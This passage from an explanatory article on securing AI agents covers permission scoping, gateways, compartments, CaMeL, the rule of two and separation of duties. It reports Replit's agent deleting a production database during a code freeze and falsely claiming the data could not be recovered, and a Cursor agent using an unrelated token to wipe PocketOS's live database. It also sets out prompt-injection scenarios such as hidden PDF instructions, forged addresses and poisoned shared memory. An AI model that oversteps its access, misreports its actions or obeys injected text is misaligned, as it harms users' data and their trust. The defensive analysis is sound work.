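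Delegating authority to an agent is awkward when the user reaches it by telephone, because OAuth normally sends the user to a web page to log in. Slides for IETF's *AI Authorization (AAuth)* proposal call this the "truck driver problem". The proposal aims to give agents user tokens in such cases so that they no longer need powerful service accounts. Agents may also delegate work to agents at other companies. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens suit one organisation and a few handovers, but do not adequately express or limit authority that passes through a longer chain.

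### Working out what a task needs

AIMS does not cover the important step of turning Alvarez's plain-English request for a summary into a list of permissions. Companies usually avoid this problem with human employees by assigning permissions to roles, since nobody has time to set them afresh for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can set the permissions each time.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a gate that grants an agent a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a role ceiling, which sets the maximum permissions for agents in each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model trained only to predict which permissions a task needs from its description. The third is a set of rules that removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests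 to outside websites.

Noyan used 600 synthetic work requests from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. To measure exposure, Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions 3 points each, the eight in the middle tier 2 each and the three least risky 1 each, so an agent with every permission scored 31.

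| Control | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three parts | 84.4% | 23% |

Scoping by task removed about three times as much exposure as scoping by role, but nearly a quarter of tasks would have failed or stopped to ask for more permissions. The first column has to be read with the second because it also counts permissions that the gate removed by mistake, so a gate that refused everything would score 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that on average at least 90% of the permissions granted were needed. No version met both.

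Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model, withheld needed permissions less often, in only 11% of tasks, but it also granted more than necessary. It left an average of 1.12 points of unneeded exposure per task, against 0.63 for the small classifier at the same settings. Noyan got a better result by changing the permissions themselves. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved recipients cut the share of tasks losing a needed permission from 21% to 18% and raised precision. The permission to read databases caused about a third of the remaining unneeded exposure, because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. A company would therefore gain more from dividing such broad permissions than from buying a better classifier.

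The failures also affect security, because each missing permission is likely to become a request for a person to approve. If a firm's lawyers approve these requests as readily as Claude Code's users did, they will bring back some of the exposure that the gate removes.

Noyan tested only legitimate tasks, so the experiment does not show how the gate performs under attack. The classifier reads ordinary language, and Noyan expects it to grant too much if an attacker can alter the task description. The firm can reduce that risk by running the classifier on Alvarez's request before the agent opens any documents. If an attacker gets past the classifier, the combination rules offer limited help. Applied to the role ceilings alone, they cut exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments and not at all in the other three. They also blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks in the departments where they had an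 effect.

### Checking every call outside the agent

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that enforces a firm's decision about what authority a task needs. The gateway runs on a separate machine, to which the agent has no credentials. When a user sends the agent a message, the user's software adds a message authentication code made with that user's secret key. The code covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once. An attacker therefore cannot forge a message from an account's owner or replay an old one.

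Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message in the session. The gateway looks up who sent it and checks whether that person's role may use the tool. It then examines the arguments, such as the file path, web address or recipient, and applies a limit on the number of calls. The gateway refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention. It also stores the passwords and keys for outside services. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway inserts the real values only after it has approved a call. (It keeps a log of its decisions too.)

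Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from recorded agent failures, with five runs per attack. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of attacks a model refused in every run ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that the test's design largely guaranteed this result, because the attacker was never the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The result still shows that the protection did not depend on which model the agent used.

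A second comparison gives better evidence for checking identity on each message. It used nine cases from the same collection of failures, and the full design blocked all of them. A version that checked arguments but not the sender blocked four. In the five it missed, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. A version with delegation tokens but no rules on arguments blocked none. For these comparisons, Kodathala rebuilt the policy logic of two rival systems rather than running their software, so the figures show what each component contributes but do not rank the products.

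The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. In a banking test from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, two models completed all their tasks with no attack and no gateway. With the gateway, completion fell to 80%, because the policy allowed payments only to known payees and blocked a genuine first payment to a new one. No injection succeeded against either model in the 20 trials without a defence, so the gateway could not reduce the number of successful attacks. It did block seven calls the models made that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes.

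These results apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A firm has to disable such tools or place the agent on a network where the gateway is the only outbound route.

### Authority that the task requires

A hijacked agent keeps whatever authority its task requires. In Noyan's figures, an average of 4.85 of the 31 points of exposure remained after the role ceiling and the classifier were applied. Only about 0.53 of those points came from permissions the task did not need. The rest, nearly nine-tenths, came from authority the agent needed, so better scoping could not remove it.

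Checking the sender's identity does not help here either. In the AgentDojo test, the injected text triggered calls through the user's own session, so the gateway attributed them to the right person. The list of known payees blocked those calls, as it would have in any other system. Kodathala also warns that several calls, each permitted on its own, can be harmful together.

At the law firm, even an exact grant would not stop a false summary. A hidden line in the opposing party's PDF could make the model leave out a filing deadline. If Alvarez only skims the file before approving it, the hash will still match and the gateway will deliver the email to the right lawyer.

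## Isolating agents, tools and data from one another

Grants and a gateway control what the document agent can request, but they do not protect it from other programs on the same server. Suppose the law firm runs the document agent and a billing agent on one server, under one operating-system account, each with its own identity and a credential for its own task. The opposing party's PDF exploits a flaw in the tool that reads files, which lets the attacker run code on the server. Both credentials are on the server's disk, so the attacker can copy them and act as either agent.

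A compartment is a part of a system isolated so that an attacker who controls it gains no access to the other parts. To check whether the document agent has its own compartment, an engineer assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. If that attacker could read the billing agent's files, use its credentials or change its behaviour, the two agents share a compartment.

### How compartments differ from related controls

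Least privilege limits how much authority a component has, while compartmentalisation is meant to keep control of one component from leading to control of another. The two agents on the shared server satisfied least privilege, since each had only the permissions its task needed, yet an attacker who broke into one gained control of both. Conversely, an agent alone on its own machine with a token for every client's folder is well separated from the billing agent but has far too much authority.

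Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them. It can stop the document agent's server from connecting to the billing agent's server, but it doesn't separate their data if both agents log in to the same cloud database with the same password, because the network rules allow both connections.

Compartmentalisation separates the parts of a system from one another, which usually takes several sandboxes, each confining whatever runs inside it. Ten agents in one sandbox may be unable to harm the rest of the server, but if they can read each other's files, they form a single compartment.

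### What each boundary stops

Operating systems give each process (a running program) its own area of memory. This prevents accidents but protects weakly against an attacker, because processes under the same account can normally open the same files. A container gives a program its own file system and its own list of processes, so code running in the file tool's container cannot open the billing agent's files. All the containers on a machine still share one kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. To escape, an attacker generally has to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, as well. Virtual machines are therefore safer for tools that open files from strangers, though they tend to use more memory and start more slowly than containers.

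The firm also decides which files each container includes. If the file tool's container has only Alvarez's matter folder, and the tool can read but not write there, an attacker cannot read other clients' papers or replace a document with a forgery. (The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise denying agents write access to logs.)

An allow list for outbound traffic names the addresses a container may contact and blocks everything else. An attacker who controls the file tool then cannot upload the settlement memo to a private server or download more hacking software. The list does not stop a leak through a permitted address, such as a file-sharing site where the attacker also has an account. It can also go out of date, which the agencies list as a separate risk.

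Sometimes people believe a network boundary exists when it doesn't. Claude models reached real companies during Anthropic's tests because of an error that began as a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A firm can guard against this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the container before the agent starts work, and again after every change to the network.

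Credentials need a separate isolation boundary. Under AIMS the harness holds them, so an attacker who takes it over can copy them. If the firm instead keeps the document store's token in the file tool's container, an attacker in the harness can request documents through the tool but cannot copy the token for use elsewhere, and loses access when the firm shuts the agent down.

Separate memory for each client prevents an agent from mentioning one client's settlement figure in another client's summary. It also prevents a hidden instruction that gets into the agent's notes for one client from influencing its work for another.

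### Separate test and production systems

Programmers try out changes on a test system so that mistakes don't affect production, the live system that customers use. An app that Jason Lemkin was building in July 2025 with the AI agent of Replit, a software-development platform, lacked that separation. It used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but after nine days of work the agent deleted the database, which contained 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, which published its own account of the incident.

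Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent had also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results deserves no more trust than its claim about recovery.

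Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases within days, a change that Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to The Stack. Replit's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database, which prevents it from deleting data the way it deleted Lemkin's. But Replit says that for most apps the agent can still read live data through a read-only copy, so the separation does not keep that data confidential from the agent. Live data can also still be lost when a user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the rename when asked, the live data in that column is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends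 on someone reading the warning.

In April 2026, a programming agent working in a staging environment, a test copy separate from the live system, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a credential that did not match. According to an interview with the head of a security vendor, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, it then found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for any operation, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

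The cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it caused a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, partly because Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

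Test and production systems therefore need separate credentials as well as separate databases, and the agent must not be able to find the production credentials. Backups need their own compartment, because a backup that the production token can delete may help after a programming error but not against an intruder who has the token.

### Agyn, a platform built from these boundaries

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that combines several of these boundaries. It runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. A company defines an agent once, and Agyn starts a separate instance for each user and task.

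At the law firm, Alvarez's message would make Agyn start a pod, a group of containers that run together. The harness would run in the main container, and the file and email tools would each have their own. Each container has its own file system and list of processes. Agyn puts a secret only in the container that needs it, usually a tool's and never the harness's. Benkovich and Valkov contrast this with kagent, another platform, which puts the credentials for the model in the pod's environment variables, settings that programs in a container can usually read.

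Each instance receives its own cryptographic identity when it starts and can contact only the services the company's policy explicitly permits. If the instance is idle for five minutes, Agyn stops the pod and deletes the identity. Agyn keeps the agent's stored files and the conversation, and reattaches them when Alvarez sends another message.

The separation inside a pod is incomplete because its containers share the loopback interface, an internal network connection through which the harness calls its tools. Benkovich and Valkov write that a compromised tool server cannot see the others, which is true of their files and processes. But an attacker who controls the file tool might still be able to call the email tool over the loopback connection, unless the email tool checks who is calling. The stored files are another weak point, because an instruction that an attacker plants in them will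 still be there when the next instance starts. How strongly Agyn separates one pod from another depends on how the company configures the machines that run them.

Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but report no attacks against it and no measurements of speed or memory use. Fifty document agents running at once would need 150 containers, because each agent needs one for its harness and one for each of its two tools. Stopping idle pods would free much of that capacity but delay an agent whenever it starts. An agent that works for half an hour a day would keep its pod for about 35 minutes, or 2.4% of the day. Running a second database also costs money, since Replit charges for the production database's computing time and storage.

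Isolation can also stop legitimate work. If the allow list omits a site that the firm's lawyers need, the agent cannot reach it. In Kodathala's banking test, the list of known payees similarly blocked a genuine payment.

### Computing the blast radius

An engineer can work out a component's blast radius by drawing the deployment as a graph. Each component is a point, and an arrow runs from one component to another if an attacker who controls the first could read, change or trigger the second. The blast radius is everything the attacker can reach by following arrows from the starting component.

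Suppose the first version of the firm's document agent uses one token for all 40 matter folders, keeps a set of notes on each matter in one shared memory, and runs on the same server as the billing agent. If we count each folder and each set of notes separately, the deployment has 86 components, connected as follows.

| Control of | Gives access to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File tool | Billing agent | Both run under one account on one server. |
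| File tool | 40 matter folders | Its token opens every folder. |
| File tool | Harness | The harness passes the tool's text to the model. |
| Harness | 40 sets of notes | The harness keeps them all in one memory. |
| Harness | Email tool | The model can call it. |
| Email tool | Mail gateway | The tool submits messages there. |
| Billing agent | Billing database | The agent updates invoices. |

If the opposing party's PDF gives an attacker control of the file tool, the first step along the arrows reaches 42 components (the billing agent, the harness and the 40 folders). The second step reaches another 42 (the billing database, the email tool and the 40 sets of notes). The third reaches the mail gateway, so the attacker can reach all 85 of the other components.

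The firm now adds two boundaries. First, it puts every agent and tool in its own container, which removes the path from the file tool to the billing agent. Then it starts a new instance for each matter that has a token for only one folder and notes on only one client.

| Deployment | Other components within reach | Documents exposed | Billing exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, one account | 85 | 20,000 | Yes |
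| With containers | 83 | 20,000 | No |
| With containers and one instance per matter | 5 | 500 | No |

Containers alone protect the billing system but none of the client papers, because the attacker can still use the file tool's token. Running one instance per matter without containers would also protect less than using both. If ten instances ran on the shared server at once, their tokens would all be on the same disk as the billing agent's.

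The attacker can still reach five components, namely the harness, one folder, one set of notes, the email tool and the mail gateway. The attacker can no longer access the harness's files directly, but text from the file tool still reaches the model and may contain instructions. No container can block that text without making the tool useless. The firm can limit the damage by having the gateway check each email against Alvarez's grant. A simple graph cannot show this limit because each arrow is either present or absent, so it overstates the damage here. It can also understate the damage because it omits paths the firm doesn't know about, such as one through an undiscovered kernel flaw.

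### Shared parts and permitted messages

Agents in separate containers may still share a memory. Suppose two document agents work for different clients but save their notes in one database. A PDF in the first client's files causes the first agent to save a note saying that all summaries should also go to an address the attacker chose. The second agent reads the note and may obey it. The attacker has then reached the second client's agent without breaking out of either container. Giving the agents separate memories fixes this, though neither can then learn from the other's work. Companies sometimes share data without knowing it. On Replit's older database system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

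A shared tool server creates a similar problem. If one file tool serves ten agents and holds ten tokens, an attacker who takes it over can open ten folders, however well the firm has separated the agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented company whose customer-support agent uses an outside scheduling component. An attacker compromises the component, which has had broad access since start-up, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If each agent has its own copy of the tool, as in Agyn, an attacker who controls one copy gains no access to the others. But the copies have the same flaws, so an attacker who can get a malicious file into a second matter can repeat the attack there.

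An administrator account can bypass every boundary. If the firm manages all its containers, databases and backups through one account, and someone leaves that account's token in the file tool's container, the blast radius in the example rises from 5 components back to 85. PocketOS had this problem with a token meant for managing domains. The firm should keep such credentials off any machine where an agent runs, and use a different account for backups.

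The hardest case is a message that one agent is supposed to send to another. Suppose the document agent reports its work to the billing agent, which prepares an invoice, and the network permits only this one connection. An attacker who controls the document agent uses it to request a £20,000 refund, and the billing agent, which is allowed to issue refunds, complies. The document agent still has no access to the billing database, but the attacker has used the billing agent as a confused deputy. The government agencies recommend that agents authenticate themselves to each other, but that would not stop this attack, because the message did come from the document agent.

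Two agents that exchange free text and act on it are therefore not fully separate compartments. The firm can replace the text with a form that has two fields, a matter number and the hours worked, and have ordinary software reject anything else. A compromised document agent could then no longer ask for a refund. It could still exaggerate the hours, so the firm would also need a limit on them or a check against another record. (Splitting a single task between agents, so that the one reading the PDF cannot act, applies the same idea.)

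### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Third-party business software can add connections that a company overlooks when it draws its graph. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had used flaws in such software to enter Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral ran the agents as attackers under Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, said the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. That access covered business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code, model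 weights (a model's trained parameters) or users' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how the test was conducted and how important it was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has independently settled the dispute.

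Anthropic's account suggests that the boundary between its business software and its models held, and nothing in the reported findings contradicts this. But the incident is weak evidence that the boundary is strong, since Cathedral says it deliberately limited its access and may not have tried to get any further. Such boundaries also don't protect information that employees write down outside them. Some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, so information about the most protected systems was available in a less protected one.

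It is harder to judge how well Anthropic had separated its business systems from one another, because neither company has named the vendors or the flaws. If a single flaw opened the sales, personnel and IT systems, they were effectively one compartment, but if each needed a flaw of its own, the boundaries between them may have worked and Cathedral's agents broke in several times. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he called the findings significant and said that outside applications connected to company systems are a problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

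Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic then disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

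## Separating the reading of untrusted text from the power to act

A strong boundary around the document agent would not stop it from leaking the settlement memo. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the opposing party's PDF to email the memo to a journalist. The attacker doesn't need to break out of the agent's compartment, because the agent can already read the PDF and the memo and send email from inside it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, noting that if one permits email, an injected prompt can make the agent send data out in a plausible message. A grant tied to one recipient would block the email to the journalist, but many agents have to write to people nobody could list in advance.

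### The three-powers rule

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending the private data out. Any tool that makes a web request can send data, even by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison distrusts filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

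Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this into a design rule that October, crediting Willison and a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these powers in one session:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing state or communicating externally

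Meta's last item is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a database, which leak no data. If a task needs all three powers, the agent must be supervised by a person or another reliable check.

The law firm could comply by letting the agent read only papers that its own lawyers wrote, or by keeping it away from client files. Either would make the agent useless to Alvarez, because a matter folder contains both the other side's letters and the client's secrets. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's power to send, by limiting its email to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

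In Meta's rule, a session starts with an empty context window, so the model sees no earlier text unless the agent keeps notes. The rule addresses only prompt injection, and Meta says that agent mistakes need other protections. Replit's agent, for example, deleted Lemkin's database without any attacker involved.

### Fixing the plan before anyone reads the documents

Some tasks need all three powers, so designers have looked for ways to divide them within a task. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison suggested using two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, which Willison welcomed in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) after two and a half years of "alarmingly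 little progress".

CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose Alvarez asks the document agent to summarise the folder and email the summary to the counsel named in the engagement letter.

1. The planning model sees only Alvarez's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the folder, obtains a summary, finds counsel's address in the letter and sends the email.
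2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the documents and labels each one with its source and the people allowed to read it.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the documents and writes the summary. It finds the hidden line about the journalist and may obey it, but it can only return text. The program has no step that emails the memo, so the worst result is an odd sentence in the summary.
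4. The opposing party has also slipped in a forged engagement letter that gives the journalist's address as counsel's. The reading model is fooled and returns that address, and the program passes it to the email tool.
5. Before the call goes out, the interpreter checks it against the firm's policy, which says that text drawn from the folder may go only to people authorised to read it. The journalist isn't one of them, so the interpreter refuses the call.

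The fixed program protects the control flow (which actions the agent takes and in what order), and the labels protect the data flow (which information ends up in which action). Security engineers call this labelling information-flow control. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to work on conventional software in the 1970s. A label can record confidentiality (who may see the data) or integrity (which sources influenced it).

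Step 5 works only if someone has written a suitable policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. A guest injected text that replaced the daughter's ID with the guest's own, and CaMeL followed its plan exactly but gave the guest access. A rule that IDs must come from a trusted source would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's genuine request.

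### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. With CaMeL on every agent, the average fell to 0.2%. They had switched off the data-flow policies, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan.

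All the remaining attacks passed from one agent to another. A coordinating agent pasted text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed these attacks by sending that text through a separate channel that the second planner cannot read. The form between the document agent and the billing agent serves the same purpose more crudely.

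CaMeL also made agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The margins of error reflect the number of tasks, not repeated runs.

Policies make the loss much larger. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own system, Elba, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The ranges cover four recent models.

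| System | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 13–17 | 4–6 |
| Elba | 14–18 | 8–10 |

A company that turned on CaMeL's policies would therefore have lost most of the work it wanted from the agent, at least on these tasks.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed arose because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Suppose Alvarez asks the agent to read a letter from the court and do whatever it requires. The court might want a form, a fee or a new hearing date, and a planner that hasn't read the letter can't know which. It can write a branch for each possibility, but an attacker who controls the text can then choose the branch. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 catalogue of defences, openly accepts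 this loss of flexibility, saying that its designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Elba lets an agent read first and decide afterwards. The agent writes its actions as small programs, and software rejects any program that attempts a forbidden action. When part of the agent reads untrusted text, that part can keep working with the text but loses the authority to do anything the text's source couldn't have asked for. This is why Elba completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies on, but it takes about three times as long to run, mainly because it calls the model more often.

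Every model resisted all 105 ordinary AgentDojo attacks even without policies, so these attacks could not be used to test whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case for Elba by replacing a sub-agent's entire prompt with the attacker's instructions whenever it received text containing an attack. This is closer to the assumption of compromise than a normal injection test, because the defence has to work after the model has failed. Over seven runs, or 735 attacks per model, 16–42% succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. Task completion fell from 67–76% to 40–48%, with margins of error of about two points either way.

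Excessive caution causes part of the lost work. If a model reads ten documents and writes one paragraph, a careful system gives the paragraph the labels of all ten, even if nine contributed nothing. A summary of public court filings could become confidential just because the settlement memo was in the same prompt. *Sightline* (2026) calls this label creep and reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced an output. It removed more unnecessary labels than seven rival methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, and let no attack through an integrity policy in the AgentDojo tests. But an estimated label can be wrong, so the firm would give up some certainty to get more work done.

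Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write out loops and branches before the agent looks at the screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that a screenshot mixes trusted buttons with untrusted text and has no separate values to label. Because language models label such content unreliably, its system hides the whole screen from the planner and uses fixed rules to reveal the trusted parts.

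### Separation of duties

Accountants have long required that one person request a payment and another approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to agents that run commands and change files. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and divides each action among four components.

1. The planner proposes an action. It can do so as a form with fixed fields for the operation, the file paths and the arguments, so nobody has to interpret a free-form command.
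2. The policy gate, which contains no AI model, applies 17 rules and answers allow, ask or deny. If the answer is "ask", a person must approve, and silence counts as refusal.
3. The executor checks that the file it is about to run is exactly the one that the gate approved, runs it and marks the approval as used.
4. The auditor reviews the record of decisions and actions on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

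The gate, its rules and the record are stored where the agent cannot write. The executor's checks address flaws found in testing. In Jing's first version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved, swap its contents and run it. A later version let an attacker use the same approval twice.

Jing wrote 313 test cases, including 117 workable attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for example by spelling a file path in an unusual way. Another 54 cases were legitimate tasks.

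| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four components | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four components and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last improvement comes entirely from the operating system's sandbox, so separation of duties complements isolation but cannot replace it. The sandbox also caused the refusals, because the gate allowed some tasks in places where the sandbox did not permit writing. The 7.7% is a prediction from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that tested its boundary (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model had predicted none of those five successes.

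Jing also tested whether instructions alone could replace the gate. Three models, told to require approval before any dangerous action, judged 150 cases five times each. They let through 90–100% of the disguised attacks. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that a hijacked agent would approve its own request, so the models would do better with an attentive person present. Their inconsistency is a clearer weakness. Even on the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model's five answers agreed in only 48.7–71.3% of cases. The models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, while the gate needs no model. The gate's searches slowed as the record grew. Finding a new approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds until Jing changed the search method, which cut the time to under one millisecond.

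Every test began with an action the agent had already chosen, so Jing did not measure how often an injection would lead the agent to choose one. At the law firm, the gate would block the email to the journalist if its rules listed the permitted recipients. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, it would have no record that the address came from the opposing party's documents.

### Mandatory access control for agents

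Under mandatory access control, a central policy decides who may use a file, rather than the file's owner as on most computers. Neither the owner nor a program acting for the owner can relax the policy. SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, applies this to agents. An administrator labels every tool, agent and database in advance, recording for example whether its output is trustworthy and how much harm it could do. While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which components have passed information to which others. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

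One of SEAgent's standard rules blocks any path from an untrusted external source to a tool that can make changes of moderate or high sensitivity. At the law firm, this would cover the path from the opposing party's PDF to the email tool, so SEAgent would block both the message to the journalist and the one to outside counsel. Another standard rule stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool, whoever the recipient is. To distinguish between recipients, the firm would need to add a more specific rule that checks the address, which the framework supports. It would also need a rule for every danger, since SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

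No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without a defence, 39.14% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a separate benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent made the correct tool call in 68–75% of cases, depending on the number of tools, compared with 63–79% for an unprotected agent. It wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that needed three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. The rules that stopped every attack on AgentDojo may also have blocked many of its legitimate tasks, as the email example suggests, and the API-Bank results would not show this. Both sets of results are single figures without margins of error, and they depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people then checked.

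The checks took less than 0.01 seconds on average. SEAgent's memory component, which selects the earlier text an agent may see, increased the amount of text the models processed by about a third on short tasks and reduced it by at least as much on long ones.

### Harm without a forbidden action

All these designs control which actions an agent can take, but an attacker can still do harm through a permitted action. A summary that omits the filing deadline would pass CaMeL's checks, just as it passes an exact grant, because the plan would be unchanged and the labels would be correct. Meta states that its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

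Fixed plans can make accidental errors harder to catch. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The coordinating agent's program, written beforehand, continued without accounting for the substitution. Labels can tell counsel that the summary draws on the opposing party's documents, but someone still has to compare it with the originals.

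### Approvers that share a model

A firm might have a second agent approve the document agent's actions. Suppose, for illustration, that injected text hijacks the document agent in 2% of attempts and the approver independently misses 10% of bad requests. Then 0.2% of attempts would succeed. But if the two agents share a model and read the same PDF, their failures are not independent, and the rate could stay near 2%. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

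Ji and colleagues found a similar weakness in IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central model plans the work and the system flags any tool use outside that plan. They planted instructions in a database that the system consulted. Attacks succeeded 3–6% of the time when the instructions reached only the models handling individual tools, but 43–55% of the time when they reached the central model. In the second case, the attacker had influenced the plan that the system was checking against. Using a different model as the approver would help less than keeping untrusted text away from the approver. Jing's gate avoids the problem because it applies fixed rules to a form and never reads the PDF.

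### People who approve by habit

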